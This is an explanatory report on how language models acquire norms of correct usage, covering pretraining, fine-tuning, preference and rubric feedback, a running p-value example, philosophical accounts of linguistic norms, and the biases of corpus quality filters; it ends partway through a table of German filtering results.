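# How language models learn which usage is correct from mixed text and expert feedback

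## What correct use means and how a model is trained

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It learns those probabilities from a corpus, a very large collection of documents that includes people's mistakes. Some people write "could of" for "could have", and others use legal or medical terms in senses that no lawyer or doctor would accept. Someone who asks a model for help with a letter, a program or a statistics assignment usually wants the correct usage, which may not be the most common.

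Developers address this gap by choosing which documents enter the corpus. Once the model can continue text, they also adjust it using judgments from paid raters, experts and other models.

A *usage* is a recurring way of using a word, construction, term or code idiom in text. A *norm of correct use* is a standard by which some usages count as right and others as mistakes. The *intended norm* is the standard that developers or users want the model to follow, and the *learned norm* is the one that the trained model's outputs and judgments actually follow. The model acquires the learned norm indirectly, through training on a *mixed corpus*, in which correct and incorrect usages (or expert and lay ones) occur together, and on feedback that only partly tracks correctness.

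### Four senses of "correct"

In its most familiar sense, correct use means correct grammar. "Could of" breaks a rule of written English, much as a missing bracket breaks a rule of a programming language.

A usage can also be correct because it fits its context. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, an essay on work by Jack Grieve and nine co-authors, explains that varieties of one language differ by dialect (the social background of the people who produce it), register (the social situation) and period. British drivers put luggage in the boot and Americans put it in the trunk, and both are correct. Politeness varies too. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, notes that speakers in some cultures can phrase a request as an order ("Get the notes for me"), while speakers in others must phrase it as a question.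 Trott also repeats a warning from Grieve's group that any collection of texts represents some variety of language, whether or not its compilers chose one. A developer who collects whatever is on the web therefore still favours some dialects and registers, without knowing which.

Correct use also includes faithfulness to a term's expert meaning. In ordinary English "significant" means important, but in statistics a result is "not significant" when the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis being tested. *From Inference to Ritual*, an article on teaching statistics in medicine, attributes part of the subject's difficulty to this difference in meaning. A newspaper that reports a "significant improvement" in school meals uses the word correctly, but a clinical trial report that uses the same phrase for a large improvement that was not tested statistically does not, even if its grammar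 and tone are faultless.

A sentence can follow correct usage and still be false. "Water boils at 50 °C at sea level" is grammatical, suits a textbook and uses every term in its accepted sense, but it is false. The *Communications of the ACM* article argues that "truthful" and "untruthful" do not apply to a language model's output, only to a larger system such as an agent that reports what a database contains. The distinction between truth and correct usage does not depend on accepting that argument.

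Correct usage here covers grammar, fit to context and the meanings experts give to words. Truth matters when using a word wrongly results in a false claim, as often happens with technical terms. People disagree about whether a word has a single correct usage.

### What each stage of training supplies

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model's only task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, averaged over the corpus, as

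Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and drops without limit as it approaches 0, so the sum falls sharply when the model treats what the author wrote as very unlikely. At each step the training procedure changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the sum. When a passage reads "I could of gone", the procedure makes "of" a little more probable after "I could", and it does the same for "have" when a passage reads "I could have gone", because the formula doesn't take into account which usage is correct.

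At this stage, the model's evidence about correctness is how often each usage appears in a given context. This evidence is useful because most people write "could have" in edited prose, but it is misleading where most people get the usage wrong.

Pretraining also takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, and then on a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. For the larger model, these three stages of training by prediction took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

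This training produces a *base model*. The model has learned a great deal, but when given a question it may simply write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of later training, describes this state as "knowledge without behavior". All training after this point is called *post-training*.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer worth imitating, and train the model to predict the tokens of that answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this by the same next-token loss as before, applied to pairs of prompt and response. The text now comes from a different source, and someone has vouched for it. But the procedure treats every token of an example as right, including any mistake its writer made, and there is no rejected answer alongside it to show what is wrong. The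 writer is often another model. Some of the example answers for Olmo 3's reasoning version, for instance, are synthetic.

Comparisons supply the missing contrast between better and worse answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and these choices form the *preference data*. According to Lambert's introductory book on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this works mainly because it is far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers can use the choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

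Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than its rival, and that both may be wrong. Suppose a user asks what a statistically significant result is. One answer rambles for a page and concludes that it means a large effect, while the other gives the same wrong definition in two clear sentences. A rater who picks the second has followed instructions, but the data now record a wrong definition as the preferred answer. Lambert adds that models can still learn from such pairs, since knowing which answer is less incorrect is useful too. Raters often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a bare choice before they train the reward model, which discards how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was.

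In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more probable. What the model learns therefore depends on the scorer. The scorer may be the reward model just described, which can grade an answer on any topic. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes such models as broad but notes that they can be opaque. For example, a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the answer earned it for its terminology or its friendly tone.

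A *rubric*, a written list of criteria, makes the grounds for a grade explicit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a language model acts as judge and assesses each criterion separately, and a program combines the results into one number. For the question about significance, a criterion might be that the answer does not equate significance with the size of an effect. A developer can therefore put part of the intended norm into words and have answers graded against it, but the grade is reliable only if the judge applies the criteria correctly.

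Automatic tests don't need a judge. A program runs the code, compares a number with the known solution, or checks a constraint on form, such as Lambert's example of a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous check, so its developers did not have to train a reward model whose noise might outweigh the signal. A test can establish that a function returns the right value or catch a syntax error, but few programs can decide whether a paragraph has explained a technical term properly. For such work, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision.

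*What Broke & Why* observes that reinforcement learning also cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, whatever the scorer. Rewarding a definition that the model gives one time in a hundred can make it the model's usual one, but if the model never gives that definition, developers have to supply it some other way, such as through example answers.

The order of the stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues used example answers, then preferences, then reinforcement learning with mainly automatic checks. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put reinforcement learning with automatic checks before the preference stage. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preferences for reasoning tasks that a program can grade. So the final feedback a model is trained on may come from a panel of raters, another language model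 or a unit test, which assess different things.

Each stage also modifies the model that the earlier stages produced. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that example answers and preference training alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training is not, as commonly pictured, a removable filter over a neutral core. On this view, the learned norm comes from everything the model trained on, and habits from the raw corpus can persist despite later corrections.

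### A running example: the p-value

A p-value is a number that researchers report when they test a hypothesis against data. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect, for instance that a drug does no better than a placebo. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the informal definition approved by the American Statistical Association: the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) puts the definition as a question: how often would data at least this extreme turn up if there were no effect and every assumption of the analysis held?

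People commonly misinterpret the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. This confuses the probability of the data given the hypothesis, which the p-value concerns, with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true and so cannot measure how probable it is.

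A p-value can be very different from the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose someone tosses an ordinary coin ten times and gets nine heads. A fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 22 of them have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the p-value is about 0.02. The probability that the coin is fair is still much higher than 2%, because almost all coins are fair.

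The misuse is a useful example because only its meaning is wrong. It is grammatical and reads like a textbook, but it departs from what experts mean and so makes a false claim about the evidence. It is also common among people with training. Hefter (2026), in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, questioned 157 psychology students who had all taken a statistics course, and 33.1% accepted it. A systematic review by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, covered 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found persistent misunderstandings in every group.

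Language models also have trouble in this area. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, found that several models gave answers that were procedurally correct but conceptually incomplete or misleading. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports a cruder mistake, in which an AI data-analysis agent seemed to treat high p-values as highly significant. Neither result shows where the errors came from, and the agent's mistake differs from the misuse this report follows.

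For the arithmetic, imagine a corpus with 1,000 passages that explain what a p-value is. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of text | Passages | Share with the misuse | Passages with the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| Statistics texts | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |

A model that only copied the frequencies in this corpus would misuse the term 45% of the time. That rate is the baseline for judging any filter, rater or rubric.

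Real error rates would depend heavily on which errors one counts. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks. Of the 28 that presented statistical significance, 25 explained it incorrectly, mostly by saying that the result had less than a 5% likelihood of being due to chance. Only two explanations contained the exact misuse in the example. A developer who counted every fallacy would discard nearly all of these books, but would judge them a fairly clean source if only that misuse counted.

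The 45% also describes the model's probabilities, which can differ from how often each answer appears. Lin distinguishes the distribution that a model has learned from the samples that a particular setting draws from it. If the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the misuse appears in 45 answers out of 100. If it always takes the most probable option, and the definition depends on a single choice of word, the correct definition appears every time because its probability is 55%.

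## Choosing whose usage is to count

Before a developer can train a model towards correct usage, someone has to decide whose usage is correct. Most linguists take a *descriptive* view and record how people actually speak and write. On the *prescriptive* view, some usages are wrong however common they are, and speakers should follow the rules. Barber and Stainton, in *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, side with the linguists against most of the traditional rules. The poet John Dryden, for instance, decided in the 17th century that stranding a preposition, as in "Who'd you buy it for?", was an error, although he often did it himself.

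Barber and Stainton also reject the caricature of descriptive linguists as people who accept anything. These linguists correct word choice in student essays like everyone else, and advice to leave language alone is itself advice about language. Barber and Stainton therefore ask when *language norming*, meaning any evaluation of language use against a norm, is defensible, and answer case by case. It helps everyone if "billion" means the same number throughout the English-speaking world. The British rule that separates the noun "practice" from the verb "practise" adds no information, because the word's position already shows whether it is a noun or a verb, yet someone who doesn't know the rule can lose a job over it.

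Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues that developers don't really model whatever people write, which might let them avoid choosing whose usage counts. Defenders of statistical models say that the proper object of study is language as people use it, noise included. On that view, there is no reason to discard badly written pages. Developers discard them anyway, often by comparing web pages with Wikipedia or books, because models trained on the filtered text perform better. Veres counted 33 uses of "high-quality" in the paper on the Pile, a training corpus, and found no explicit definition. He suspects that developers are letting grammaticality in "by the back door", and proposes the name *corpus model* because such a system models the characteristics of its training text, not a language as such.

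The name suits a base model better than a finished assistant, because training on raters' judgments, which are not corpus frequencies, has also changed the assistant's weights. But whoever hires the raters favours some people's usage over others', just as the compiler of a corpus does.

### Four candidate standards

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) uses the case as an example of a dispute about meaning. The same dispute arises when a user asks a model whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable.

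If majority usage is the standard, a tomato is a vegetable, because most people group it with other vegetables. Most readers will understand the majority's usage, and pretraining picks it up without extra work. Barber and Stainton also argue on practical grounds that people need some common standard and that current practice is the sensible default. However, most people can misapply a word, as they might with "libel" and "slander", and the majority also depends on who is counted. In the invented p-value corpus, the correct definition has a 55% majority. If general web text made up 90% of the passages instead of 70%, the misuse would have a 55% majority. The misuse becomes the majority usage once the web share passes 80%, although nothing about statistics has changed.

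If correct usage means the usage of a particular community, the answer depends on which community is chosen. Cooks, for example, call the tomato a vegetable, while botanists call it a fruit. A developer who follows the community that will use the model avoids marking a whole dialect as a mistake. Barber and Stainton find no basis for the complaint that "That ain't no bird" is illogical, and they object that a prestige dialect makes people who didn't grow up with it, such as speakers of African American English, do the work of adapting. But a community can share an error. Most introductory psychology textbooks, for example, explained statistical significance incorrectly.

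Experts can usually give reasons for their answers and settle cases that confuse everyone else, but their distinctions may still be useless for the purpose at hand. Somebody also has to choose the field, because a botanist would call a tomato a fruit and a customs lawyer would call it a vegetable. Experts within one field also disagree.

An authority's rule has the advantage of being definite and public. The ruling in *Nix v. Hedden* makes the tomato a vegetable, but only for taxation. In programming languages, as Veres stresses, the written grammar determines which programs have acceptable syntax. Authorities have less power over speech. The Académie française, France's official language body, promotes French replacements for English words and has displaced some of them, but "le week-end" is still the standard term in European French. A developer can likewise write rules and train a model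 on them. One rule might be to call the tomato a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking, which is probably the most useful answer and draws on the usage of two communities.

### Evidence that never defines the norm

Abram Demski, in *Learning Normativity*, argues that no source of this kind can define correct usage. The essay is a research agenda in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and its main example is how people learn a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes but mostly learn to tell them from correct usage. Linguists have spent years trying to write down the rules children come to follow, and have not finished.

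Demski considers three sources of evidence, beginning with common behaviour. It is informative, but a learner who copies all of it will also copy errors such as "could of". Demski also says that a system trained only to imitate should never exceed human performance. That is too strong for errors that most writers avoid, since a model that always picks the most probable option can avoid them too. His claim is more persuasive for errors that most writers make.

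People can also label examples as correct or incorrect. Demski notes that people recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it, but they still make mistakes. An American rater may mark a British writer's "the team are playing well" as an error, although it is correct in British English.

Stated rules have exceptions. A schoolbook may tell writers to put "an" before a vowel, but following that rule produces "an university". The teacher can cover more cases by amending the rule to refer to sounds instead of letters, but Demski argues that the rules people can state never seem to cover every case. Nearly everyone learns correct usage, even though it could differ from what any of the three sources indicates.

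His argument applies to natural languages. A programming language's specification is the final authority on its syntax, but it doesn't specify which of two valid programs an experienced programmer would find readable.

### Three demands on a learner

If no source is the final authority, a system has to allow for error in every source it learns from. Demski's first requirement is therefore that the system treat no feedback as perfect.

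Take a model that gives a probability of 0.8 to "disinterested" being acceptable in the sense of "bored". (These figures are invented.) A rater marks it as an error. If the training procedure treats that mark as a gold label, meaning as the truth, the probability falls to zero, and in a strict calculation no later evidence can raise it again. Demski discusses two gentler methods. In a *Jeffrey update*, the person giving feedback names the probability that the model should move to, say 0.3. The model can revise this later, but somebody has to know that 0.3 was the right figure. With *virtual evidence*, the person says only how strongly the mark should count. If a rater is three times as likely to mark a real error as an acceptable usage, then

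odds after = odds before × strength of evidence = (0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 3) = 4/3

which is a probability of about 0.57. A judgment of equal strength in favour of the usage would bring it back to 0.8.

Treating each mark as weaker evidence doesn't help when all the raters make the same mistake. Three marks of this strength, counted as independent, lower the probability to about 0.13, even if the raters all took their objection from one old style guide. Demski's later essay *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* cites this kind of systematic bias as the reason feedback must also be *reinterpretable*. The system should be able to work out what a judgment meant and revise that reading later. It might learn that these three marks should count as one, or that a certain rater objects to every British spelling.

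Reinterpretation also matters when the categories change. Suppose that raters have sorted thousands of foods into fruits and vegetables, and the system finds that the distinction is neither good botany nor good cooking. Demski wants the system to keep the information in those labels. The label "vegetable" on a tomato is still evidence that people put it in salads and sauces. Similarly, a rater who rejects "John and me are married" may be applying a rule of formal grammar that doesn't hold in conversation, but the rejection is still good evidence about usage in job applications. A single comment can also have several readings. People who call a sentence "weird" usually mean that it is unusual, and sometimes that it is bad.

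The third demand concerns the *loss function*, the number that training minimises. A developer who wants correct English could use the number of faults that a grammar checker finds on each page. A model trained hard to reduce that number might write short, safe sentences that pass the checker but that people may not want to read. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or programs optimise for it. The developer could instead train a reward model on raters' choices, but would then have to specify how it should learn from raters who contradict each other. Another model could learn which raters to trust, but it would also need a loss function.

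Demski thinks that each of these steps helps but none solves the problem, so he wants no loss function to be final at any level. *Four Motivations* says that designers write a loss function to point roughly toward good results, but the system receives it as an exact target. Demski wants the system to keep learning at every level and to share what it learns across levels, since people cannot give separate instructions for each. He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, since a label on the answer alone would not reveal, for example, that a model had defined a p-value correctly only because the question was in formal English.

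As a proof of concept, Demski sketches a system of *recursive quantilizers*, which choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The agenda reports no experiment, so its support comes from argument and examples.

### If every context has its own norm

Language may be a poor example. In a review of the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a research website, Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021) object that language as a whole has no single correct usage. News organisations differ in how they require reporters to treat facts, and what fiction readers will accept varies by genre and by reader. The reviewers think that people who write general rules of usage usually have a social or political aim, and that the rules have little to do with how anyone acquires a language.

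The reviewers accept that it may make sense to speak of superhuman syntax and grammar. Creative or compelling writing differs because its norms do not extend the rules of grammar. A system could outperform people at many tasks, each with its own norms, but that wouldn't bring it closer to one ideal use of language. The reviewers consider Demski's concerns about uncertain feedback valid but think the example distracts from them.

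Much of the agenda still applies if "correct" always means correct in some context. People break the norms of their own context, as in the invented example where 10% of statistics texts misuse "p-value". Frequency therefore still differs from correctness within each context, and would even if the language stopped changing. Labels can still be wrong, and a rater can now also err by applying a sound norm in the wrong context, like the American who objected to "the team are playing well". That makes reinterpreting labels more important, since "wrong" may mean "wrong in a legal contract". The case against a final loss function doesn't depend on there being a single norm.

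Letting the standard of correct usage vary by context weakens the idea that superhuman performance is progress towards a single standard. Demski's list includes immaculate spelling, which a developer can check once someone has chosen British or American spelling. It also includes prose more exciting than any human author's, for which there may be no common scale. Varying standards also make learning harder, because each context supplies only part of the data and the system has to recognise which context it is in.

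Contexts can also be defined too narrowly. If general web text counts as a context with its own norm, then the misuse of "p-value" is correct there, because 60% of the passages contain it. If each speaker counts as a separate context, nobody ever makes a mistake. A developer who accepts the reviewers' objection therefore needs a reason to say that the web writers are wrong about p-values but cooks are not wrong about tomatoes.

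### Deference and correction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gives part of that reason in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are identical. Even so, "elm" means elm when he says it, because he relies on other English speakers who can tell the difference. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. Similarly, people who wear gold rings or discuss the gold standard need to know the word "gold", but they don't need to know how to test the metal, since a small group of speakers can do that for them.

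Putnam hypothesises that every linguistic community has at least some terms that depend on a division of linguistic labour. He gives "chair" as an example of a word that doesn't. A word can also acquire a division of labour over time, as "water" did with the rise of chemistry. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, while a word like "chair" is more like a hammer, which one person can use.

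A health blogger can write about p-values without being able to define them, much as Putnam could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Putnam's examples are substances and species, but "p-value" fits his description of a term whose criteria only some of its users know. The blogger intends to use the statisticians' term and gets it wrong, so the misuse doesn't become a second, popular meaning even if most web pages share it. A cook who calls a tomato a vegetable, by contrast, isn't relying on botanists for the word's meaning. Someone writing a trial report relies on statisticians for the meaning of "significant", but a newspaper reporter usually doesn't.

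One way to tell such cases apart is to see how people react to correction. In *Linguistic Mistakes*, Reiland discusses a speaker who thinks that "arcane" means ancient. This speaker is misusing the word, which is different from saying something false, and will adjust when told. Some philosophers reply that the speaker adjusts only to be understood, and that no rule of language is involved. Reiland answers that nobody speaks English without intending to use its words with their English meanings. He concedes that the dispute depends on whether one starts from shared languages or from individual speakers. A developer doesn't need to settle it, since people who ask a model for a definition want the shared meaning on either account.

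Reiland also compares norms of meaning to the norms of law, etiquette and games, which do not by themselves give anyone a reason to follow them. Whether a model should follow the botanist or the cook therefore depends on what its users are trying to do.

Schlangen makes correction central to his account of meaning. He distinguishes *norm conformance*, behaviour that fits a norm, from *norm participation*, which includes offering the norm as a reason, asking others for theirs and challenging them. Someone who says "there is a tiger" commits to there being a tiger and to its being a four-legged animal. A listener can dispute whether the animal is a tiger, or dispute the norm itself by asking "Says who?" Kiesselbach (2020), in *On being bound to linguistic norms*, similarly observes that speakers occasionally appeal to a norm to align their usage with each other's, and holds that such appeals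 are clearly prescriptive.

Such exchanges are common. Schlangen cites a study across several languages in which people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study, about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to a repair. Few of these exchanges, though, will have been arguments about the norm itself.

Outside a few fields with authoritative classifications, developers are unlikely to find a single set of correct norms in their data. Two gardeners, for example, can agree on every fact about a plant and disagree about whether it is a weed. A sceptic could say that a sufficiently accurate model would need no correction, and that conformance would then look just like participation. Schlangen replies that this assumes a single set of correct norms exists and that developers could find it in their data.

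Schlangen, writing in 2022 with GPT-3 as his example of a current model, held that language systems were capable only of conformance. Chat models now explain their choice of words on request and often change it when a user objects, which is some of what he asked for. A model that changed its wording after every objection would still fail his test, since participants also defend a usage when they have good grounds for it. Schlangen adds that a system cannot suffer the consequences of what it asserts, so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility. If a model gives patients a wrong definition of a medical term, someone at that organisation must be able to answer when asked on whose authority it was given.

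### What to decide before collecting data

A developer can settle the following questions before choosing any documents or hiring any raters.

- **Which contexts will the model serve, and how will it recognise them?** If a prompt gives no clue, the model needs a default, and the developer should know whose usage that default favours.
- **On which words do speakers defer, and to whom?** For "p-value" the answer is statisticians, even when the person asking is a schoolchild who needs simpler wording. For "vegetable" it depends on the task.
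- **What exactly counts as a mistake?** For the introductory psychology textbooks, the answer decides whether a developer keeps most of them or hardly any.
- **What will raters record besides a verdict?** Without the context, the rater's background, their confidence and their reason, nobody can later tell a real error from an unfamiliar dialect.
- **What should the model do when the norm itself is in dispute?** It can follow one side, or it can say that botanists and cooks use the word differently. Raters need to know which of these to reward.
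- **Who can challenge the standard, and who can change it?** Usage changes and developers make mistakes, so someone needs the authority to revise a rule and to decide what happens to the labels that raters produced under the old one.

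## Filtering the corpus for quality

After developers decide whose usage counts as correct, they have to apply that choice to far more text than anyone can read. The German part of FineWeb2, a web collection, contains 496 million documents. Developers therefore use a *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that selects which documents enter the corpus. Some filters only remove rubbish, such as menus and broken code. Others rank pages by how closely they resemble writing the developer already trusts, which builds a norm of usage into the corpus, often one that nobody has stated.

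### How a classifier scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer picks a small set of reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles or popular answers from a question-and-answer forum, and draws an equal number of pages at random from the raw web. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its words or its meaning. The developer then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the reference set.

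The developer can keep every page that scores above a threshold, or sample pages at random so that higher-scoring pages are more likely to be kept. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists examples of both. The open corpus RedPajama used a cutoff of 0.25, while GPT-3's developers sampled by score, which lets in some pages that a threshold would exclude.

If the classifier is as accurate as possible, its score for a page x is

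s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how probable such a page is among the reference texts and p_web(x) is how probable it is on the raw web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 4 in every 1,000 reference texts and also 4 in every 1,000 web pages. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up only 2 in 1,000 reference texts but 0.5 in 1,000 web pages, and it scores 0.8. The second kind ranks higher even though the reference set contains less of it. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike most of the web as well as like the references.

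This procedure does not mark sentences as right or wrong, so an article that misdefines the p-value in an encyclopaedic style can outscore a chatty blog post that defines it correctly.

### Rules and language-model raters

Heuristic filters need no reference texts. Lucy and colleagues tested 19 rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. The rules remove pages that are too short, contain too much repeated text or too many symbols, or lack common English words such as "the", "of" and "with". They take little compute, and anyone can read them to see why a page failed. They will discard a bare list of product codes but keep a fluent page full of errors like "could of".

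A language model can instead rate documents against written criteria. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational corpus, Llama 3 rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running so large a model over the whole web would cost too much, so a much smaller model, trained to reproduce those ratings, did the filtering, typically keeping pages that scored at least 3. The standard of quality then depends on how the criteria are worded and on what the large model tends to rate highly.

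Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters showed larger rises. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed after rewriting when their originals had scored 2 or less. Most pages stayed on the same side of the threshold, and the rewriting may have altered some content despite the instructions. Still, a filter that measured only educational value should have given the rewritten pages nearly the same scores as the originals.

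The large model's ratings caused part of the trouble. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students per page, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The computation a filter requires also influences which one a developer chooses. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, notes that filters built on language models generally perform well but take far more computation to run than simple word-based classifiers. Its developers used the simpler kind and focused on the reference texts, which they chose by checking whether training on each candidate improved a model. This method relies less on the developer's taste, but the tests used to measure improvement then determine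 what counts as good text.

### Reference texts set the norm

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description. They trained a classifier to separate Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web, and it correctly sorted about 92% of held-out documents. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles all belong to one genre, and the researchers could link each school to census data on its neighbourhood.

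Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about seven percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and doubling local home values was associated with a one-point increase. Each effect is modest, and together the factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food, while pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

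The scores also had little relation to other standards a developer might have had in mind. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found only a weak correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 67 points above those on the comparison question, whereas a high mark from the examiners was associated with a gain of about three points. The examiners were judging English, so this is fairly direct evidence that the filter did not measure correct usage.

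The filter also did not separate reliable news from unreliable news. Its scores for about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate highly were not significantly different from its scores for about 7,700 articles from outlets they rate poorly (p = 0.085). This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a large difference would probably have been detected with so many articles.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it. They tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. Four of the quality filters shared a design and a sample of ordinary web pages and differed only in their reference texts, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the references alone.

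The researchers simulated keeping the top-scoring tenth of all pages. The filter that used pages linked by Reddit users as its reference kept 32% of sites about news and media and 43% of sites by self-described game developers. The filter that used Wikipedia kept 26% of sites about research and universities and 33% of sites by sopranos. When the researchers instead simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth, the Reddit-based filter discarded 31% of home inspectors' pages.

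Filtering for quality can remove specialist usage. To a home inspector, "flashing" is a strip of material that keeps rain out of a roof, and a model can learn that sense only from text by or for people who use it. Most of the model-based filters gave higher scores to pages with more of an occupation's own vocabulary only if they already favoured that occupation. Otherwise, the extra vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score, so a filter can remove experts' usage because it is specialised.

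Contrary to the study's prediction that organisations, which can afford editors, would fare better than individuals, every filter tended to favour individuals' pages. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many were product catalogues. Subject often had a stronger effect than location or type of owner, particularly in the quality filters. The English detectors also had a geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages also contained text in another language.

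Dialect raises the same problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak. It appeared in 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, a broad web corpus, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in the mainstream English of white Americans. By the study's counts, a list of banned words also removed about 8% of all documents from the corpus C4 but 37% of those identified as African American Language.

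These figures depend on a classifier trained on Twitter posts to recognise African American Language, and it makes many mistakes. Native speakers checked C4 documents that the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, and found features of the variety in less than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of 16 filters used the same threshold on another corpus, so some of the text that the filters scored low was probably junk that deserved removal. The texts in African American Language were also shorter on average, and shorter pages tend to score lower.

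Two of the three filters that did not disadvantage the variety had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so formal reference texts don't always put it at a disadvantage. Deas and colleagues also found that most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. If so, a developer who wants a model to understand the variety would need to add suitable text, with its speakers' involvement, as well as loosen the filter. These changes may not affect how the model treats those speakers in its answers.

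### What filtering does for the model

Developers accept these side effects because filtering works. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested filtering on German, which has enough web text to train a model but not enough to discard most of it without repeating the rest. They built filters for coherence, factual content and educational quality, and trained models of 350 million parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens each. Where a filter left fewer tokens than that, they trained the model on those tokens several times.

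| Training text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Passes | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherent pages | 100 | 1 | 36.48 |
| Factual pages | 65 | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational pages | 33 | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 28 | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| Another group's selection for grammar and style | 21 | 4.8 | 33.14 |

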